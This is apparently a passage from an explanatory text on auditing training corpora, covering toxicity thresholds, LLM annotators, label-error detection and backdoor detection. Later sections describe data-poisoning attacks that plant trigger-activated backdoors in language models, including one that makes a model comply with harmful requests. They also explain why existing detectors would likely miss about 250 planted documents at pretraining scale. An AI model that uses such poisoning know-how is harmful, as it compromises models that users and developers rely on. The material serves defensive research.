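Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its results at four thresholds might look like this:

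| Flag documents scoring above | Harmful documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 950 | 4,950 | 95% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 990 | 85% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 650 | 200 | 65% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 20 | 30% | 94% |

Lowering the threshold can only add documents to the flagged set, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls because the added documents have lower classifier scores and are less likely to be real problems. No setting in the table gives both high precision and high recall, and getting both would require a better classifier.

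The right setting depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $s$ be the probability that a document is harmful, $c_k$ the cost of keeping a harmful document and $c_d$ the cost of deleting a clean one. The expected cost of keeping the document is $s\,c_k$ and the expected cost of deleting it is $(1-s)\,c_d$, so deletion is the better choice when

$$s>\frac{c_d}{c_d+c_k}.$$

If keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing a clean one, the auditor should delete anything above 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of documents scoring 0.3 are in fact harmful. Perspective's developers calibrated it on comments, and there is no guarantee that the scores mean the same thing on patents or novels. (When harm is much rarer than in the calibration data, the true probabilities tend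 to be lower than the scores suggest.)

Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Word lists also have a threshold, the number of matches required to flag a page. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hateful only if it contained at least three terms from their list, because single matches produce many false alarms. A cutoff of one term would have flagged 17.78% of pages, and a cutoff of ten 1.16%. This choice changes the apparent amount of hate speech on the web fifteenfold, and no cutoff is obviously correct.

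A threshold that is reasonable on average can still be unfair to some groups. If a classifier gives higher scores to clean documents in one dialect, more of them will be wrongly flagged at any given threshold. Raising the threshold keeps many of these documents from being flagged but doesn't eliminate the difference between dialects. To detect the problem, an auditor has to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each dialect, which requires hand-labelled texts in each.

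### Language models as annotators

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples for every category, but a large language model can often apply a category from a written description alone. A model that does this in place of a human coder is called an LLM annotator.

The prompt works like a codebook. For the category "threat", it might contain a definition of a threat as a stated intention to hurt someone, a note that a news report quoting a threat doesn't count, a few borderline cases with the right answers, and an instruction to reply with a single word. The auditor inserts each document into the prompt, sends it to the model, and records the label. Including the full guidelines helps, because a vague instruction leaves the meaning of "harmful" up to the model, as it was left up to Röttger and colleagues' coders.

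The auditor can then change a category by editing a paragraph instead of collecting a new training set. The auditor can also ask for a reason with each label, which helps find gaps in the codebook, although the stated reason may not be what produced the label.

To check the model's labels, people label some of the same texts without seeing its answers. Nobody should have used these texts while writing the prompt, because the auditor may then have tuned the wording to fit them. Agreement between the model and a person is most informative when compared with agreement between two people. If two trained coders reach a kappa of 0.56 with each other and the model reaches 0.55 with each of them, it is about as consistent with them as a third coder would be.

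For rare faults, it is better to check flagged and unflagged documents separately. Suppose the model flags 10,000 documents out of a million. People read 200 of these and find that 150 are harmful, so precision is about 75% and the model has caught roughly 7,500 harmful documents. They then read 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged documents and find two harmful ones, which suggests the model missed about 1,980 and has a recall of 79%. But two cases in 1,000 are consistent with between about 240 and 7,100 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 51% to 97%.

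The first major objection to LLM annotators is the amount of computation they need. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes two arithmetic operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), while training on a token takes six. Having a 70-billion-parameter model read a corpus once would therefore take over three times as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it, and few developers would use more computation to check the data than to train the model.

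They can avoid most of this computation by using the large model to build simpler tools. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a 70-billion-parameter model read 24,453 papers on the subject and list the key terms. A program then scanned the corpus for those terms, and over 90% of documents contained too few to need further attention. A small classifier could judge the rest. It had learned from about 198,000 documents, with biology texts labeled by experts and general ones by a language model. Running it on the documents the word list had flagged took less than 1% of the computation used to train the final model.

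In this arrangement, the classifier can correct the word list's false alarms, but it can't catch problematic documents that the list missed. It may also learn the mistakes in the language model's labels. Another way to save computation is to use a probe, which reads a property directly from a model's internal activations. A later section compares probes with LLM annotators on the same data.

The second objection is that labels can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the categories or the version of the model. This matters most for rare faults, because even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can wrongly flag more extra clean documents than there are harmful ones in the corpus. An auditor can test for this by running several wordings on the same thousand documents and measuring how well the labels agree, and can then record the exact prompt and model version used for the full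 scan. Agreement between wordings isn't evidence that the labels are right, because a language model can make the same mistake with every wording and across a million documents, whereas a team of human coders will make different mistakes.

### Whether filtering helps the model

Developers can't always tell from an accurate scan of a corpus what they should delete. To find out whether deletion improves the model, researchers have to compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data.

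An early experiment by Gehman and colleagues came close to this. GPT-2 had already trained on toxic text, and they trained it further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. They then gave it harmless sentence openings and had it write 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 would be toxic fell from 48% to 23%. Preventing the model from producing words on a blocklist lowered it only to 43%. The choice of data made a difference, but the model still produced toxic text fairly often, possibly because it retained some of what it had learned from the original corpus.

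Longpre and colleagues filtered the data before training. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. The C4 versions started from a copy made without the blocklist. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they set at 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. For other versions, they removed documents that a classifier rated as low quality. They then fine-tuned each model on tasks that included 30 sets of questions and compared the results.

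Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at answering questions. Removing low-quality documents improved the models on most tasks, even though it left less training data, but made them produce more toxic text. One plausible explanation is that, contrary to what people expect, the more toxic documents in these corpora tended to be better written. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones, and books were both the most readable and the most toxic source, so a toxicity filter would remove a lot of good writing.

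This result no longer settles the question, partly because the models were small by current standards. The researchers also used Perspective both to choose the documents and to judge the models' output, so the classifier's biases affect both the selection and the evaluation. Finally, they removed a very broad category of text. Rudeness occurs in all kinds of text, so it is hard to delete without losing much else.

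O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a much narrower body of knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they deleted every document with two or more terms from their word list, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A third model had the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage the classifier reviewed each match and only those it confirmed were removed, which came to 4.96% of documents. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the word list's matches in that stage to be false alarms. The researchers had chosen to accept such losses to miss as little as possible.

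The researchers measured the effect with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The test is flawed because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models scored about chance on this second version, and the researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

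The benefit also lasted through further training. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and earlier methods for suppressing knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the text the filter had targeted. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the suppression in models that O'Brien and colleagues had treated after training instead of filtering their data.

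Specialist knowledge seems easier to filter out than a tone. Facts about virology are concentrated in documents with a distinctive vocabulary, and a model has few other places to learn them. But O'Brien and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal every harm from filtering. A model could keep its scores in history and common sense while getting worse at understanding a dialect that makes up 0.1% of its data, the kind of loss Dodge and colleagues feared from C4's blocklist.

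A filtered model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract, so a search tool could supply what the filter had removed. Filtering the data and also suppressing the topic after training prevented this, except when an attacker both trained the model further and put the text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those filters work as well as the ones in published experiments, or whose writing they remove.

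## Finding mislabelled and planted examples

Word lists and toxicity classifiers examine only the text, so they miss examples whose text is ordinary but whose label is wrong. An auditor can find many of these errors by training a model on the dataset and looking for labels that don't fit what it learned from the other examples. If 99 out of 100 insults are labelled "harmful", a classifier will learn that insults are harmful and predict "harmful" for the hundredth, which doesn't match its label. The auditor doesn't have to describe the error in advance, but most of the labels must be right.

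### Confident learning

The model is often wrong too, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding which disagreements between model and label to treat as label errors. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) proposed a rule that works with any classifier that outputs a probability for each class.

The auditor starts by getting out-of-sample probabilities, which come from a model that didn't train on the text being checked. A large model can memorise the label of every text it trains on, including the wrong ones, and would then give them all high probability. To avoid this, the auditor splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted.

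Next, each class gets its own threshold. For class $j$, this is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ over the set $X_j$ of texts labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x).$$

Models tend to be more confident about some classes than others, and a threshold per class corrects for that.

The auditor then counts the texts in a table of given labels against likely labels. A text's likely label is the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, the auditor picks the most probable one, and if none does, the auditor leaves the text out of the table.

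Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "safe" and 0.6 for "harmful". If the model gives a text labelled safe a 0.7 probability of being harmful, the text counts as a likely error, because 0.7 is above 0.6. A text labelled harmful with a 0.7 probability of being safe doesn't count, because 0.7 is below 0.8. Picking the more probable class would have flagged both. The rule treats them differently because 0.7 is higher than the probability the model usually gives "harmful" on texts labelled harmful, but lower than the probability it usually gives "safe" on texts labelled safe.

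For 1,000 texts, the table might look like this:

| | Likely safe | Likely harmful | Below both thresholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled safe** | 760 | 40 | 100 | 900 |
| **Labelled harmful** | 6 | 54 | 40 | 100 |

To estimate the total number of errors, the method assumes that the uncounted texts in each row have the same error rate as the counted ones. Of the 800 counted texts labelled safe, 40 are likely errors, which gives an estimated 45 errors among all 900 texts with that label. Of the 60 counted texts labelled harmful, 6 are likely errors, which gives an estimated 10 among all 100. The total estimate is 55 wrong labels, or 5.5% of the dataset.

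The auditor can delete the 46 texts in the two error cells, or use the scaled estimates and delete the 45 "safe" texts with the lowest probability of being safe and the 10 "harmful" texts with the lowest probability of being harmful. For human review, Northcutt and colleagues found it useful to rank texts by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative. The "safe" text with probabilities of 0.3 for safe and 0.7 for harmful gets a score of −0.4, and reviewers start with the lowest scores.

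The table can also expose a bad set of categories. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. An auditor who found a similar overlap in a codebook for text would do better to rewrite the two definitions than to correct each label.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The probabilities can be somewhat off for every text, as long as the errors don't push them across a threshold. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so all harmful texts are equally likely to be labelled safe.

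The second assumption is doubtful for labels of harm. Coders are surely more likely to misjudge sarcasm than a plain threat, and Sap and colleagues found that raters' politics affected how they judged posts in African American English. A model trained on labels with a shared bias learns that bias, so its predictions will match the wrong labels and confident learning is likely to miss them, though it can still find scattered mistakes.

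### How many flags people confirm

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio to see how common label errors are. Five crowdworkers looked at each flagged example, or at each one in a random sample where there were too many flags. They chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

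Averaged over the ten test sets, workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong. The three text collections did better than that average:

| Test set | Texts | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed as errors | Majority for the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 (88%) | 22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 |
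| Amazon (product reviews) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 |

A reviewer of the IMDB set reads only the 1,310 flagged texts instead of all 25,000, and more than half of those flagged have a problem. But the last column shows that many of these problems aren't simple mistakes. Workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of the flagged reviews (13%). For the other 552 confirmed errors, no answer got a majority. A review that praises the acting and pans the plot may have no correct label when the only choices are positive and negative.

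The method did much worse on some image sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flags. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning flags and those people recognise. Some of the false alarms in the ten test sets were correct but unusual examples, such as a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. In a text collection, the method could similarly flag a correctly labelled post in a rare dialect, so an auditor who deletes all flagged texts without reading them risks the same kind of loss that C4's blocklist caused.

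The 3.3% is a lower bound because people checked only flagged examples. We don't know how many errors the method missed, so these results give its precision but not its recall.

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily help. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on images with wrong labels, larger models reproduced the wrong label more often than smaller ones and gave the corrected label less often. They suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, which confident learning has the most trouble finding.

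### Watching a model learn

Confident learning usually requires training several models. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, needed only one training run, because they recorded how the model's predictions changed along the way. Training consists of several passes over the data, called epochs. After each of $E$ epochs, they noted the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to an example's label, and then calculated the mean and the standard deviation:

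$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

They call the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability". An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.5 and a high variability of 0.29, so it is ambiguous to the model. One with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.12 and a variability of 0.04. The model consistently gave that label a low probability, as we would expect if the label were wrong.

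To test this idea, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 common-sense puzzles, and trained the model again. The confidence scores of the flipped examples fell. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score perfectly separated flipped from clean examples in a test with equal numbers of each.

They then ran this classifier on the original labels. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample from each dataset without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the rates were 76% and 4%.

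The rates for unflagged examples suggest that the classifier missed most of the problems in both datasets. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande puzzles have a problem, that is about 5,200 puzzles, compared with about 21 among the flagged ones. The same calculation for SNLI gives roughly 11,400 problems among the flagged pairs and 19,400 among the rest, for a recall of 37%. These estimates are rough because the samples were small, but small samples can't explain a gap as large as WinoGrande's. The classifier probably detects only blatant errors because it learned from flipped labels on easy examples.

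Low-confidence examples are worth reading, but deleting them all unread would be a mistake, because difficult examples can be the most useful ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested them on a separate set of similar puzzles. Training on the lowest-confidence third gave 87.2% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the highest-confidence third and 86.0% for the whole dataset. In SNLI, human annotators also often disagreed about the labels of low-confidence examples.

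### Comparing the error detectors

Researchers have proposed many more such methods, often testing each only on a new dataset of their own. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, reimplemented 18 of them and ran them on the same nine English datasets.

Methods for finding mislabelled examples can be divided into flaggers, which mark each label as either an error or not, and scorers, which rank labels by how suspicious they are. Confident learning is a flagger, and the confidence score from dataset cartography is a scorer. A fair comparison has to judge the two kinds differently, because precision and recall suit a flagger, but a scorer has neither until someone picks a threshold. If a scorer puts 80 real errors in its top 100, it is very useful to a reviewer with time to read 100 texts, however badly it ranks the rest.

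Some of the methods don't need a trained model. The variation method, for example, looks for the same words in the same context with different labels. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories with the names marked, "Wimbledon" is labelled a location in the text of one article and "miscellaneous" in its headline, though both refer to the Wimbledon champion. Klie and colleagues call such labels inconsistent, because more than one label is defensible and the annotators chose differently for similar cases. They call a label incorrect only when there is a single right answer and the annotators chose something else, such as marking the city of Durban as a person. The variation method needs repeated phrases, so it is of little use for whole reviews or chatbot responses, which rarely repeat.

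A large language model can also look for label errors. It doesn't have to train on the dataset first, so it won't pick up the annotators' shared mistakes from their labels, although it may have similar biases of its own. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that this approach found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets. When the language models were more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the human labels were wrong. That is in the same range as the confirmation rates for confident learning on text, but the datasets differ, so this doesn't show that either method is better.

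Correcting the labels improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. It also raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15%, since some of their apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. There is a trap here for auditors. If people review only the labels that a language model disputes, every correction in the model's favour raises its score, while the errors it shares with the annotators stay in the data. To get an unbiased score, they would also have to review a random sample of the labels it agrees with. (Reversed labels in preference pairs are another kind of label error, which the sections on SAE features and probes take up.)

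### Planted examples and spectral signatures

All these methods look for examples that a model fits poorly, so they tend to miss successful planted examples, which a model fits easily. Suppose an attacker adds an odd phrase to some positive film reviews and labels them negative. Since the phrase appears only in reviews labelled negative, a classifier quickly learns to rely on it. Cross-validation doesn't help much, because the parts of the data used for training contain the phrase too. The model will still give the planted label a high probability, so confident learning won't flag the example.

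Researchers call the resulting behaviour a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. In 2018, two groups found that they could detect planted examples from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. This was five years before the first papers on SAEs in language models.

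Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they collect the activations $R(x_i)$ of all the examples with that label from one of the network's later layers and subtract their average $\bar R$. They then find the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most and score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

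$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

They remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

A simplified case shows why the direction of greatest variance tends to point at the planted examples. Suppose that 5% of a class is planted, that clean and planted activations each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the centres of the two groups are 11 units apart. Along the line between the centres, the variance of the whole class is

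$$1+0.05\times0.95\times11^2\approx6.7,$$

while in directions at right angles to that line it is still 1. The method therefore picks the line between the groups. The average of the whole class lies only 0.55 units from the clean centre, so a typical planted example scores about 109 and a typical clean one about 1.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the squared distance between the two centres is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the planted share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The required distance grows as the planted share shrinks, from about $11\sigma$ at 5%, as in the example, to about $24\sigma$ at 1%.

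The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 planted images to one class, each with a small mark as the trigger. In the main experiments, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of marked test images. The method removed all but a few of the planted images in most runs, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. After that run, the new network still put only 2.0% of marked images in the attacker's class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Looking for the same pattern in the raw pixels didn't work, which suggests that the network has to learn the trigger before the planted examples stand out.

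The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of planted examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also examine one class at a time. They compress the activations from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example, then use a standard algorithm to divide each class into two clusters. They argue that the network gives planted and clean examples the same label for different reasons, so their activations should fall into different clusters.

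In one test on film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, until the planted reviews made up 10% of the negative class. Clustering separated them from the genuine negative reviews without error. The researchers then listed the typical words in each cluster. The larger cluster had words such as "bad" and "dull", while the smaller one had "good", "fun" and the signature itself, so a person could see what was wrong without knowing the trigger beforehand.

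The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when a class is clean, so the auditor also has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, and a cluster with only 10% of the examples would stand out. But some clean classes split 70 to 30, and so did a class of traffic signs in which 30% of the examples were planted. A second check, which measures how well separated the clusters are, also failed on that class because the clean and planted versions got the same score.

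The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. The new model should mostly give clean examples their existing label, but should mostly give planted examples the label of the class they came from, because it never learned the trigger. In the film review test, it classified 95% of the planted reviews as positive.

To use spectral signatures, an auditor has to estimate the number of planted examples but doesn't have to decide whether each class contains any. With activation clustering, the auditor gets a verdict on each class and a group of texts to read, but has to train another model for each suspicious cluster. Activation clustering also works less well when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed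 pixel in CIFAR-10, which leaves planted and clean activations too close together to separate. Tran and colleagues removed most of the planted images in their single-pixel tests of spectral signatures, so a subtle trigger doesn't defeat every method that uses activations.

### Text without class labels

Both audits begin by sorting examples by label, but most of language models' training text has no such labels. Each token could count as the label for the text before it, but a document contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a planted behaviour may extend over many of them. The methods still suit labelled tasks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which concerns models trained on program code, still describes running the calculation one label at a time.

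If an auditor treated the whole corpus as one class, the direction of greatest variance would probably reflect a large, harmless difference, such as the one between English prose and program code. Dividing the corpus into two clusters would probably reflect the same difference. Chen and colleagues' most reliable check couldn't be used either, because it relies on examples reverting to their original labels, and these documents have no labels.

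An auditor may be able to create useful groups. For example, a language model could sort the responses in a set of instruction examples into those that comply with the request and those that refuse. If an attacker had planted examples of compliance with dangerous requests, they might stand out among the thousands of harmless requests in the first group. But if the planted responses contained subtly insecure code, they would be grouped with all the normal code. The auditor therefore has to know something about the backdoor already to choose groups that suit it.

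### How few planted documents suffice

Planted examples can also be rarer in a corpus than in these experiments. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave the larger models proportionally more clean text but planted the same number of documents.

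The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. With 250 planted documents, it worked at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

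These results are a problem for a defender who relies on the methods above. The smaller CIFAR-10 attack also used 250 planted examples, but they were mixed with only 5,000 others in one class. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus were about as long as the planted ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be planted. For Tran and colleagues' guarantee to hold at that rate, the planted group would have to lie about $1{,}900\sigma$ from the clean one, compared with $11\sigma$ in the CIFAR-10 attack. The method might work at a smaller distance, because the guarantee only gives a sufficient condition, but the image experiments give no evidence that it would work at this scale.

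Reading and scanning don't solve the problem either. A person would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted example. If a detector caught all 250 planted examples and wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, only 1.6% of the documents it flagged would be planted. It would also have to recognise triggers that nobody has seen before.

But 250 examples may not always be enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and a more complex one might take more examples. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

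They recommend research on filtering data before training and on searching the trained model for hidden behaviour afterwards. Filtering alone may not be enough, because in work they cite, a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data. But the attacker has to choose the planted documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the corpus and the model for as long as they remain available, including with methods developed after the attack.

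## Discovering problems nobody had named

Auditors use confident learning to find wrong labels and spectral signatures to find planted examples, so with either method they have to decide in advance what kind of fault to look for. Tulu 3's habit of adding "I hope it is correct" to maths answers fits neither category. To find a problem like that, an auditor needs a method that produces the category itself, which might be a word that appears suspiciously often, a group of similar texts, or a sentence about how two sets of texts differ.

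### Words that occur together too often

The simplest method is to count how often two words occur in the same text and compare the count with chance. Suppose that in 1,000 texts, word A occurs in 50, word B in 40, and both in 20. If the words were unrelated, we would expect to find both in only 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 texts, so they occur together ten times as often as chance predicts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

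$$\text{PMI}(A,B)=\ln\frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}=\ln\frac{0.02}{0.05\times0.04}=\ln 10\approx2.30.$$

Church and Hanks introduced the measure for pairs of words in 1990, but it works for any kind of label. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) applies it to labels on photographs to find which concepts are associated with "man" and which with "woman".

PMI has no fixed maximum, which makes scores hard to compare. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides it by the value it would have if the two words never occurred apart:

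$$\text{NPMI}(A,B)=\frac{\text{PMI}(A,B)}{-\ln p(A,B)}=\frac{2.30}{3.91}\approx0.59.$$

An NPMI of 1 means that the words always occur together, 0 means no more often than chance, and −1 means never.

*Two Roads Diverged* (2016), a study of Twitter posts, warns that PMI gives rare words disproportionately high scores. Normalising doesn't fix this, since two misspellings that each occur once, in the same text, have the maximum NPMI of 1. An auditor therefore has to ignore words below some minimum count or adjust the counts.

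Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used PMI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) to explain a strange result in two well-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs in which dataset cartography later revealed thousands of doubtful labels, and MultiNLI is a similar collection from more varied sources. Crowdworkers built both by reading a sentence and writing three new ones: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.

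The researchers trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. Properly judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, so the classifier should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label. Instead, it was right 67% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34% for guessing, and 52% to 54% of the time on MultiNLI, compared with 35% for guessing.

The classifier's accuracy didn't show what in the wording was giving the labels away, so Gururangan and colleagues calculated the PMI between each word and each label. They first added 100 to every count to stop rare words from scoring highly by chance. If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs once, in a "definitely false" sentence, has adjusted counts of 101, 100 and 100 and a PMI of only 0.007 with that label. A word that occurs 1,000 times, always in such sentences, has adjusted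 counts of 1,100, 100 and 100 and a PMI of 0.93.

The words most associated with false sentences included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", because negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. "Sleeping" also scored highly, since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the first sentence describes. True sentences tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this, since their example paired a sentence about two dogs running through a field with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors". Length also helped predict the label, as half of the sentences with 12 or more tokens were ones that might be true.

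Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. They come from shortcuts people took when writing the sentences, and models had learned them. The best of the three models the researchers retrained correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI test examples that the simple classifier had got right, but only 72.7% of the others.

Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer removes every false sentence that contains "no", a model can learn that "no" means a sentence isn't false. Some easy examples are also worth learning from, such as those that show a dog is an animal. The researchers therefore suggest balancing the artifacts across labels instead.

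*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) argues that PMI is more transparent than measures based on embeddings, and anyone can indeed check a surprising score by reading the texts behind it. But Gururangan and colleagues only had to compare each word with three labels. Without labels, an auditor would have to compare every word with every other, which means 1.25 billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000. Most of the highest-scoring pairs would be unsurprising, such as "dog" and "leash".

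### Topic models

A topic model reduces those billions of pairs to a few dozen lists of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The best-known one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003.

LDA assumes an odd account of how people write. There are $K$ topics, and each topic $k$ gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary a probability $\phi_{k,w}$. Each document $d$ mixes the topics in its own shares $\theta_{d,k}$, which add up to 1. To produce each word, an imaginary author picks a topic at random according to the document's shares, then picks a word according to that topic's probabilities. The probability that any given word in the document is $w$ is therefore

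$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{d,k}\,\phi_{k,w}.$$

("Dirichlet" is the name of the probability distribution from which the model draws the shares and the topics. With the usual settings, it favours documents with few topics and topics with few common words.)

Although nobody writes like this, a program can work backwards from this account to find the topics that would best explain a real corpus. One common procedure starts by giving every word in every document a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and picks a new topic for each, favouring topics that are common in the rest of the document and in which the word is common.

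Suppose the word is "shot", and 30 other words in the document are currently assigned to a basketball topic and five to a crime topic. If "shot" makes up 1% of the basketball topic and 2% of the crime topic, the weights are 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 and 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the program picks basketball with 75% probability. After many passes over the corpus, the assignments stabilize.

The auditor gets a list of the most probable words in each topic and the proportion of each topic in each document. The auditor has to name each topic. For example, a list that begins "court, judge, appeal, defendant" is presumably about law. The auditor also has to choose $K$. If it is too low, unrelated subjects share a topic, and if it is too high, one subject is split among several.

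LDA's topics follow subject matter because the model ignores word order and relies on words that are frequent in some documents and absent from most, as a subject's vocabulary typically is. For example, it treats "the user corrected the model" and "the model corrected the user" as identical. Tone depends more on common words such as "please", "just" and "not", which occur in documents on every subject. People often delete the most common words before fitting the model, because otherwise these words would fill every topic's word list.

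Intent is even harder to detect, because a request for help writing a phishing email shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help recognising one. LDA could reveal thousands of gambling advertisements in a corpus, but it is unlikely to reveal that chatbot responses flatter the user, since flattery can accompany any subject.

### Clusters of embeddings

Embeddings remove one of LDA's limitations, because they can match texts that have no words in common. Auditors often group the embeddings with k-means, which places $k$ centres among them, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

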